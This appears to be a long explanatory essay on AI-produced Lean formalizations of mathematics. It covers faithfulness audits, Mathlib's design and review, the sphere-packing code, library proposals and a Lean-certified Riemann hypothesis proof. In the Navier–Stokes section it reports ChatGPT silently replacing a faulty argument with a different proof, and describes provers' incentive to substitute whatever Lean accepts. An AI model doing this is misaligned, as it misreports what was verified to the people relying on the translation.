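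ATLAS, the library that Meta's agents made from 26 textbooks, has drawn some of the harshest criticism. Its developers relied mainly on other AI models to check that the statements were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several Lean users who inspected the library themselves. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book, the agents had succeeded only with results that were already in Mathlib. These reports cover only two of the 26 books, so they don't give a rate for the whole library, but they make it hard to accept Meta's overall figure of 71 percent without a human audit.

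### When the definitions are missing

The risk of a misstatement depends heavily on how many new definitions the statement needs. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, which an AI agent translated into Lean. The risk of mistranslation is fairly low because most of the conjectures involve only integers and simple operations on them. Lean's own benchmark favors problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup.

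By contrast, Mathlib lacks some of the concepts involved in the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about which features of a geometric shape come from polynomial equations. In November, a proposed Lean version of the statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Someone who wanted to be sure that the statement was right would have to check the relevant definitions before anyone tried to prove it.

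The startup Axiom Math has already proved a theorem that raises the same difficulty, the classification of finite simple groups. It gives a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built, consisting of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's Lean statement belongs to Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. Most of that code doesn't affect what the theorem means, but according to Xena Project, about 5,600 lines do, because they contain the definitions. Gonthier's statement of the four color theorem depends on only about 140 such lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

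He thinks the best evidence by far that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a wrong definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. A definition that every group satisfied would make the proof trivial. So people still need to read those 5,600 lines.

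### OpenAI's October release

The 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6 cover 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an internal model produced them, using about as much computing per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company planned to add more Lean code over time. Its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues". Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had repaired 14 of the proofs and retracted three others.

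Estimates differ on how much of the release has Lean code. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42 percent. In November Buzzard estimated that around 45 percent of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but he also counted 290 theorems with Lean code. The estimates measure slightly different things, since several papers can belong to one problem and an incomplete formalization counts as "some Lean code" but not as a certificate. OpenAI may also have added code between the two dates.

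Buzzard found that the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13 percent, does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still considers an impressive result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and he suspects that the company published it while some formalizations were unfinished. Comparator would accept this code despite the missing main theorem if someone gave it the corollary as the trusted statement, because the code does prove the corollary.

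For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare the Lean statement with the paper. Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so by October 10. A week later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the papers differ from their Lean versions "in subtle or significant ways".

Some of the most important results have formal statements that are among the easiest to check. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A reader can check the Lean statement without following any of the 199-page proof. The statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

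### A different proof of the right theorem

The sharpest dispute over a formalization concerns a result OpenAI announced in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. The software blogger Willison quotes the company's account that the proof took about 88 hours and the Lean version another 17, using GPT-6 Astra.

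OpenAI published a long paper along with the Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues show that the two do not match. One of their examples is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth periodic function F of two variables and an operator N, which takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the function N⁻¹F, whose N-derivative is F:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

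The notation C^m refers to the size of a function and its derivatives up to order m. To bound m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code uses m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves and need the sum to converge. With four extra derivatives, the waves of frequency k shrink like 1/|k|³, which is just fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate with 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

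In the second example, the proof has to show that two solutions of the equations with the same data are equal. The paper bounds an integral using one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean code also uses the gradient of that difference and gets its bound by a different method. Neither bound follows directly from the other.

The same thing can happen with a one-line proof. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that only has to produce code that Lean accepts has an incentive to repair a bad argument, or to replace a good one with something easier to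 formalize.

They conclude that the Lean code does not show that OpenAI's paper is correct. That is right, but only a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one would put the theorem in doubt. If the formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true, however little that proof resembles the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim to have found an error in the paper. The weaker version of Lemma 8.6 was evidently strong enough, since the rest of the Lean proof works. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the result is correct, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

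There is also good reason to trust the formal statement, because the people who wrote it had no stake in OpenAI's proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the statement from that collection and changed only things such as notation and imports.

It is also normal to change a proof in order to formalize it, as the Flyspeck and Liquid Tensor teams both did. In describing its code, OpenAI promises formalizations of the paper's "results", not of its arguments. But because of the mismatch, a mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 as printed cannot rely on Lean for it, and a referee still has to check the written argument.

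Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A faithful translation is possible only if such an n exists, and no program can decide that for every equation. The problem is easy to overlook in Lean because the usual definition of "smallest" returns 0 when no such n exists. Then r is 1, and Lean accepts that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

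The argument is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. No program can decide which statements have proofs either, yet AI systems prove many statements. A human translator would have the same trouble with the textbook. The mistakes in benchmarks and in ATLAS are mostly ordinary ones, such as missing hypotheses and crude definitions, and no theorem prevents an AI system from avoiding them.

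### How can people check a statement?

The most direct method is for someone who knows both Lean and the subject to read the statement and its definitions. Buzzard thinks this is usually easy for an expert, and such a reader would notice the zeros in his version of Fermat's Last Theorem. But experts still miss errors. At least one human reviews every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and the audit still found 14 unfaithful statements in 100. Careful reading also takes time, and few people know enough to check the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups.

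A mathematician who doesn't read Lean can ask an AI model to translate the statement back into English. An accurate translation would reveal a missing hypothesis or a wrong symbol, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone then has to check this second translation too. The English wording can also hide a mistake. Buzzard's false statement becomes "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1 and would see nothing wrong.

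AI models can compare the two versions directly. A version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that had written the Lean code, found the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes, but the question had named the lemma and suggested a discrepancy. Without such a hint, false alarms are a serious problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, found 91 percent of the errors, but only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. It was especially poor at detecting mistranslated hypotheses and conclusions. Models like this can help experts decide what to read first, but can't replace them.

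The author of a definition can test it, much as a programmer tests software, by proving a few simple facts that should hold if the definition is right. A test that x² + x + 1 has odd coefficients would have failed under the faulty definition. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 test statements, and its contributors have proved nearly all of them. Tests can still miss mistakes in definitions, because these tend to be in cases that nobody thought of.

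Automatic provers can find some incorrectly formalized statements. The Formal Conjectures maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs. A quick disproof usually means that someone left out a condition, and a quick proof of a famous open problem is just as suspicious. The method works less well when an incorrectly formalized statement is also hard, because the prover fails on it just as it would on the correct version.

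The best protection is a trusted statement that people wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof. Nobody can then adjust the statement to suit the proof, and comparator can confirm that the proof proves that statement. In 2026 this worked for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and for the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Both formal proofs settled statements that were already in Formal Conjectures. But most theorems have no such statement, and when one exists, the protection depends on the statement being right.

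A proof may not settle what people wanted to know, even if its formal statement faithfully copies the official problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four alternatives, and OpenAI proved two of them. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. That loophole is in the official problem and was not introduced by the formal statement.

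## Why does the shared library need people to design and maintain it?

AlphaProof, the Fermat agents and nearly everyone who writes Lean start from Mathlib, the community's library. Lean checks that the theorems in it follow from the axioms. But as *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) points out, people want more from a library than logical coherence. They want definitions that are convenient to use, theorems general enough to cite in new situations, and names that make a result easy to find. People have to check for these qualities themselves because Lean doesn't.

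According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), Mathlib grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 in its first two years. It had 73 contributors, and 11 maintainers who decided what went in. Hales reports that it had reached 2.5 million lines by October 2026. In a library of this size, one awkward definition can slow down thousands of later proofs.

### How a definition slows down later proofs

The positive whole numbers form a commutative monoid under multiplication, which means that the order and grouping of the factors don't matter and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The numbers are also ordered by size, and multiplication preserves this order, so if a ≤ b, then c × a ≤ c × b. This makes them an ordered commutative monoid.

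A library should contain one general proof of each fact about such structures, rather than a separate proof for each number system. For example, if a ≤ b and c ≤ d, then a × c ≤ a × d ≤ b × d. The same argument works for the real numbers with addition in place of multiplication.

The designer still has to choose how a theorem will express the assumption that M is an ordered commutative monoid. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, compare two ways:

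```
[OrderedCommMonoid M]

[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The first line is "bundled", meaning that one class (Lean's term for such a description) contains the multiplication, the order and the rule that connects them. The second is "unbundled", with a separate class for each. The bundled version is shorter, and Mathlib used to have it.

The disadvantage of bundling is that the library needs many more combined classes as it grows. A commutative monoid in which every element has an inverse is a commutative group, and an order in which any two elements are comparable is a linear order. A bundled library therefore also needs `OrderedCommGroup`, `LinearOrderedCommMonoid` and `LinearOrderedCommGroup`. With ten kinds of algebraic structure and three kinds of order, it could need 30 combined classes, whereas an unbundled library needs only ten algebraic classes, three order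 classes and a few rules connecting them.

The extra classes slow down proofs that have nothing to do with order. When a proof uses a fact about commutative monoids, Lean has to establish that the object is one, and it searches the ordered classes too because each of them contains a commutative monoid. The search is slowest when it fails, because Lean stops only after trying every possibility. Such failures are very common because many tactics try one approach and fall back on another.

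Yuyang Zhao rewrote the ordered classes in unbundled form. These searches then took 20 percent less time, and all of Mathlib compiled 6 percent faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to the classes for functions that preserve structure, which reduced the computation needed to build the library by 19 percent. The bundled design became a poor choice only when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3 and changed which searches were slow.

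Combining structures causes another problem, which Lean programmers call a diamond. One can get a commutative monoid from a linearly ordered commutative group in two ways, by ignoring the inverses and then the order, or the order and then the inverses. Both ways have to give the same multiplication, and Lean has to be able to check that they do.

Powers show how this can go wrong. In any monoid, x³ can be defined as x · x · x, but Lean's natural numbers already have their own power function. The two definitions always give the same answer, but most tactics don't unfold them far enough to confirm this, so a lemma about powers in monoids might fail to apply to an ordinary expression such as n³. Mathlib's definition of a monoid therefore includes a power function, along with a proof that it amounts to repeated multiplication. For the natural numbers, Mathlib's designers used Lean's existing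 function, so the monoid power and the built-in power are the same function.

A good definition can also save work for everyone who uses it. Lee gives the example of a group, where every element a has an inverse a⁻¹. Textbooks often require both a⁻¹a = 1 and aa⁻¹ = 1, but Mathlib's definition requires only the first, because the second follows:

$$a a^{-1} = \big((a^{-1})^{-1} a^{-1}\big)\, a a^{-1} = (a^{-1})^{-1} (a^{-1} a)\, a^{-1} = (a^{-1})^{-1} a^{-1} = 1$$

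Anyone showing that a new object is a group then has one fewer fact to prove. The kernel would accept either definition, and it would also have accepted the slow ordered classes for as long as people kept them.

### Renaming, repairing and updating

Contributors constantly rename, generalize and reorganize what is already in Mathlib, and any of these changes can break proofs elsewhere. If someone renames a lemma, every project that cites it under the old name stops compiling. Contributors therefore keep the old name for several months with a marker that points to the new one, so users see a warning instead of an error.

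Programs called linters look for common problems in the code. Baanen and colleagues count 53 linters in Mathlib and the packages it depends on. One flags hypotheses that a proof never uses, since an unused hypothesis often means the theorem is more general than its author realized. A prototype linter flags subtraction of natural numbers where the result might be cut off at 0, a frequent cause of misstatements.

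Another linter looks for proofs that work now but are likely to break. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using a large collection of lemmas, while `rw` replaces one specific expression. If `rw` comes right after `simp`, the proof depends on exactly what `simp` leaves behind. When somebody later adds a lemma to the collection, `simp` may change the goal so that `rw` no longer finds the expression it needs, and the proof fails even though nobody has edited it.

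Contributors also have to keep up with Lean, which has a new version every month. The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was by far the largest update, because the two are practically different languages. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that produced a rough translation, and volunteers then went through about a million lines in ten months, at a rate of about a dozen files a day. To save time, they left more than 5,000 notes where the translation needed a workaround. About 1,500 remained in mid-2025.

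Programmers call such postponed work technical debt, because it makes every later change a little harder. Each week a script counts the known items and posts the total to the community's discussion board. Baanen and colleagues worry that people will concentrate on the items the script counts, so the community also keeps a list of problems that are hard to measure, such as directories that no longer make sense.

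### Who reviews new code?

Contributors propose changes to Mathlib in pull requests, and a maintainer has to approve each one. In mid-2025 there were about 30 maintainers and about 1,500 open pull requests. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* reports just under 2,000 open requests that September, or more than 60 per maintainer. Some of these were not waiting for a reviewer, because they needed changes from their authors or depended on other requests. But most maintainers also have teaching or administrative duties, and the library has grown much faster than their number, from 13,000 lines per maintainer in 2019 to roughly 63,000 in 2025.

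Reviewers check whether a result is already in the library in another form, whether it could be more general, and whether its definitions will cause trouble later. They don't need to look for logical mistakes, because the proof assistant does that. Maintainers also turn down correct mathematics if nobody on the team knows the subject well enough to maintain it. The community tells contributors that Mathlib does not aim to cover all of mathematics.

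New reviewers come from among the contributors. Anyone may comment on a pull request, and people whose comments are useful can join an official group of reviewers, who recommend requests to the maintainers. In the year before *Growing Mathlib*, about one in three accepted requests had such a recommendation. Regular meetings let newcomers review code alongside experienced people. When requests in one field wait too long, the maintainers know they need to recruit someone there.

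AI-written pull requests strain this arrangement. Mathlib allows them, but contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, understand all the code, and be able to vouch for it. According to the guidelines, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, integration and maintainability, and when someone submits it without learning Lean, the contribution takes more of the maintainers' effort than it is worth. Reviewing a beginner's work takes time too, but the beginner may become a reviewer, while someone who passes the review comments on to a chatbot probably won't.

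AI has become much better at formalization since March, so the judgment may be out of date. The difference in speed has certainly grown. Armstrong's three formalizations from September and October total 892,000 lines, and each took two days or less, while Mathlib grew by about 600,000 lines between August 2025 and October 2026.

### The sphere-packing code

One project has already had to decide what to do with a large amount of correct AI-generated code. Maryna Viazovska, a mathematician in Lausanne, proved in 2016 that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space is to center them on the points of the E8 lattice. In early 2024 she began to formalize the proof with Sidharth Hariharan, an exchange student who wanted to learn the mathematics from her.

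Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that much of their early work was design. They defined a packing by its centers and the minimum distance between them, and added the balls later. The proof uses integrals along paths in the complex plane. Mathematicians can usually change such paths freely, but Mathlib had the necessary theorem only for rectangles, so the team chose paths with straight sides and right angles. They also wrote a tactic for arithmetic with complex numbers and contributed an important function, the Eisenstein series E₂, to Mathlib.

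In the fall of 2025 the startup Math Inc. used its AI agent, Gauss, to fill 30 of the project's `sorry`s, including an integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company then stopped writing. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. told Scientific American that its team was very small and had decided to focus on improving the AI.

According to the Sphere Packing Project's own history, Math Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, emailed Hariharan on the evening of January 29, 2026, to suggest coffee. The next morning, Han said he needed help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

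Gauss had taken five days to get from the team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean to 80,000 lines with no `sorry`. The team checked that it had not altered definitions or used extra axioms, and agreed to a joint announcement. Gauss soon completed the 24-dimensional case in about 500,000 lines. Hales says this later came down to about 200,000.

Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, recalls in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that members of the Lean community had two worries. One was that the company would present the result as a success for AI alone, when a group of mostly early-career researchers had spent almost two years on the preparatory work. The more serious worry, in his view, was that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he thought the formal proof was "close to worthless" on its own. The participants had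 wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work. Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) is fairly careful about credit, saying that the company "helped" to verify the result.

The team at first planned to clean up the code and add it to their repository. Math Inc. had already tried once to clean it up, cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000, and Hariharan and colleagues report that this was harder than generating the proof. Some proofs were hundreds of lines long, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Gauss often repeated an argument where a person would have turned it into a lemma. It also introduced many small definitions with few or no basic lemmas about them.

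Missing lemmas make code hard to repair. Suppose a project defines an even number as one of the form 2k, and 50 proofs use that formula directly. If someone later changes the definition to "leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2", all 50 proofs may break. If the proofs had instead cited a few basic lemmas, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even, only the lemmas would need new proofs.

By October the team had given up on the cleanup. Avigad and colleagues write that it was more trouble than it was worth, and that the team was better off throwing the code away and doing the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. They say Math Inc. "tried to hijack" the project and contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology. In its own history, the team is much friendlier, calling the result extraordinary and looking forward to more collaboration. Hariharan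 and colleagues also mention one theorem, about spaces of modular forms, that Gauss proved in more generality than the project needed. Still, if the people with the most reason to use the code decided to start again, the code probably has little value as part of a library.

### Should people formalize everything now?

On September 8, 2026, Jared Lichtman of Math Inc. announced the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to put all known mathematics into formal code. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) endorses the plan and reports Lichtman's estimate that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, or 4,000 times as many as Mathlib has.

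Asher's main argument is that people are already formalizing the same background mathematics several times. The new argument in OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, is short but relies on a large theory from the early 20th century. A formalization that assumed two results from this theory took about 33,000 lines, but a complete one took 1.2 million. The next proof to use the theory could require much of that work again, because most one-off projects never reach Mathlib and their definitions don't fit together. Asher wants a single public library where people define each concept and prove each result only once.

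Compiling and reviewing 10 billion lines would now be harder than writing them. At the speed of the Fermat run, one group of agents could write them in about 23 years, or 100 groups in less than three months. The Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine, so at the same rate 10 billion lines would take nearly six months. Human review in the style of Mathlib would not be feasible, because at Mathlib's recent rate of growth the library would take about 20,000 years to reach that size.

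Avigad and colleagues, who include Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Kim Morrison, also want nearly all of mathematics in formal form. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, reports that they think most of it could be formalized within three years. What worries them is the rush. They believe that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none, and that a grand failure could set the field back decades. Among the conditions they set for any large library are these:

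- It builds on libraries that people manage, Mathlib in particular.
- It avoids duplicates and states theorems in general form.
- Reviews take place in public, and the code is open source.
- It stays compatible with new versions of Lean and Mathlib.
- It sets standards from the start, with no plan to fix bad code later.

They also want a nonprofit platform on which mathematicians control the tools.

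The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Asher admits that the Fermat code would be hard to build on, and he too wants a coordinated public library. They differ mainly over whether the library can grow first and improve afterward. The sphere-packing episode is evidence that it can't, since cleaning up 60,000 lines was already too much trouble. But that was in the spring and summer of 2026, and better models may make such work easier.

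It is less clear that bad formalizations do lasting damage. The sphere-packing team carried on after Gauss finished, and Buzzard has continued his Fermat project despite Anthropic's proof. But both projects had established teams with their own reasons to continue. A student looking for a thesis topic, or a funder choosing between proposals, might well avoid a theorem that a company has already announced as formalized.

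### A library written by AI

Tau Ceti is a Lean library meant to get the speed of AI without giving up standards. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. AI systems write and review all the code, while people write the roadmaps, which set out what to formalize, and the rubrics for the AI reviewers. The reviewers use the rubrics to check generality, reuse, naming and the design of definitions, and to look for empty statements and for difficulties that an author has moved elsewhere instead of solving. A pull request may add at most 3,000 lines.

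People still make the most important design decisions, because Tau Ceti always follows Mathlib's. Tau Ceti's developers say those decisions reflect lessons that Mathlib's contributors learned over years of expert use. To protect Mathlib's reviewers, nobody will submit Tau Ceti's code to Mathlib, though Mathlib contributors may adapt any of it. Tau Ceti's developers also acknowledge that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They expect trust to come as people and AI systems prove more theorems that use them and connect them to other parts of mathematics.

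Morrison and Commelin have also proposed a far more permissive library called "merely true". It would accept any proof that compiles, with no human review. At each new version of Lean, maintainers would delete every file that no longer worked and leave AI agents to restore it. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, likes the idea but fears that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. He also suggests accepting a rewrite only if it lowers a score such as

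$$\log T + \log V + \log \sum_i t_i^2 + \log C$$

where T is the length of the code, V the number of linter warnings, tᵢ the length of each proof, and C the computation needed to compile it. The third term rewards splitting up long proofs. One proof of length 200 contributes 40,000 to the sum, while two proofs of length 100 contribute only 20,000.

AI systems could train on a score like this, much as they train on whether Lean accepts a proof. But the score can only compare versions of the same mathematics, because adding a theorem always makes the code longer. It also doesn't measure whether a definition will suit theorems that nobody has written yet. The blogger expects the code with the best score to be strange in ways nobody intended.

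Companies are now building libraries too. On November 4, 2026, Axiom Math released a formalization of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference for algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Axiom describes it in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* as the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. If it works as described, it supplies a great deal that Mathlib lacks. But the agents had an unusually well-designed source to follow, because hundreds of mathematicians had spent two decades organizing the Stacks Project into small results with permanent labels and explicit links. Axiom also credits the abstractions in Mathlib.

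### What would show that AI can design a library?

The most direct evidence would be other people using the library. In November 2026, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti. This is encouraging for a new library, but one of the nine is Tau Ceti's own roadmap repository and two are versions of the same algebra package. Another, SphereCeti, comes from the account that hosts the sphere-packing project. A more convincing list would include many projects by people with no connection to the library, and show how much of it they use and how often its updates break their proofs.

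Existing benchmarks don't quite test design. In the one Cabannes describes, mathematicians wrote and audited the target statements, and the AI systems had to build the definitions and lemmas needed to prove them. A system succeeds if it completes the proof, even if nobody else could use what it built. To test design, the benchmark could give those definitions to a second system, or to a person, with a different theorem from the same field to prove. If the definitions are good, the second proof should be shorter than one that starts from Mathlib alone.

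Even if Tau Ceti became popular, that would be weak evidence that AI can design a library by itself, because the project follows Mathlib's decisions. It would be stronger evidence if Mathlib's maintainers replaced one of their own basic definitions with one an AI system proposed, and later proofs became shorter or faster to check, as they did after Zhao's change to the ordered classes.

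## What is missing when a proof is checked but nobody understands it?

Mathlib's maintainers can reject code that people would find hard to use, but mathematicians could hardly reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had made with Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no paper. Alpöge decided not to publish the versions in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end at that point.

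Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859 about the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. Thousands of published results assume it.

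### A certificate within a day

Alpöge did not have to write the formal statement, because Mathlib already had one. With its conditions rearranged and its variables renamed, it is:

```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, z ≠ 1 → riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In English, if zeta is 0 at z, and z is neither 1 nor one of the easy zeros, then the real part of z is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta is infinite there, while Lean has to give the function some value there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. It also imports nothing outside Mathlib, so none of the 17 million lines affects what the theorem means. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups,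 by contrast, depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

The checks followed the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four in the proof's favor. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Comparator and a similar tool confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. According to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, the kernel with a correctness proof, took a little over three minutes on 64.

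The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, as the Chinese news outlet 澎湃科技 pointed out in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). Alpöge's code also proves four theorems about the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Sutherland checked all five theorems, and so did Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also explains why the formal statements have the intended meaning. The evidence for the four additional theorems is therefore strong too. The code does not cover the much broader families of functions for which mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

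### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's note includes a timeline of the last six weeks of Alpöge's work, from October 6 to November 16.

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. There the task is to show that an equation has few solutions. Suppose it has N of them, and someone constructs a polynomial of degree d that is zero at every solution m times over, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

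$$N m \le d, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

There are at most 20 solutions when d = 100 and m = 5. More repeats give a better bound, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation here. Claude then proposed imitating repeats with a chain of theta lifts, each turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

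Readers of a difficult proof can usually ask its author why a step works. Alpöge, the author here, can explain the original strategy, but he acknowledges that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He also acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of the mathematics, which he is still learning.

### How much of the argument people can follow

Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), traces the main steps to the Lean code. They concern sums such as

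$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The Riemann hypothesis keeps G(y) within about 0.046√y of log 2π. For y = 10, G(y) is about 1.861 and log 2π is about 1.838. The difference is 0.023, and the hypothesis allows 0.146.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G, whose height grows like y to the power β, where β is the zero's real part. The proof combines many such sums and shows that the combination stays below a bound, x to a power barely above 1/2, throughout intervals arbitrarily far out. A zero to the right of the line with real part 1/2 would produce a wave that exceeds this bound. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

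Number theorists know this last part of the argument well. The hard part is proving the ceiling, which takes up most of the code. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese report on efforts to shorten the proof, puts the final argument at 6.6 percent of the whole. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of which Mathlib lacked.

Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof, posting a 164-page version the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later. The guide reduces the ceiling to 13 hypotheses in classical language but doesn't fully prove any of them. Jimmie Adriazola, at Arizona State, used Claude to produce a 73-page account that also marks the steps it assumes without proof. Readers can learn from either one how the proof fits together, but neither yet explains why its hardest part is true.

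### Proof as understanding

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. One of his examples is the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. He thought the controversy reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about it.

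He also described what happened in his first subject, foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved important theorems quickly, but few people could follow his write-ups. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although many interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving other people the background and ways of thinking they needed, and many of them proved theorems of their own.

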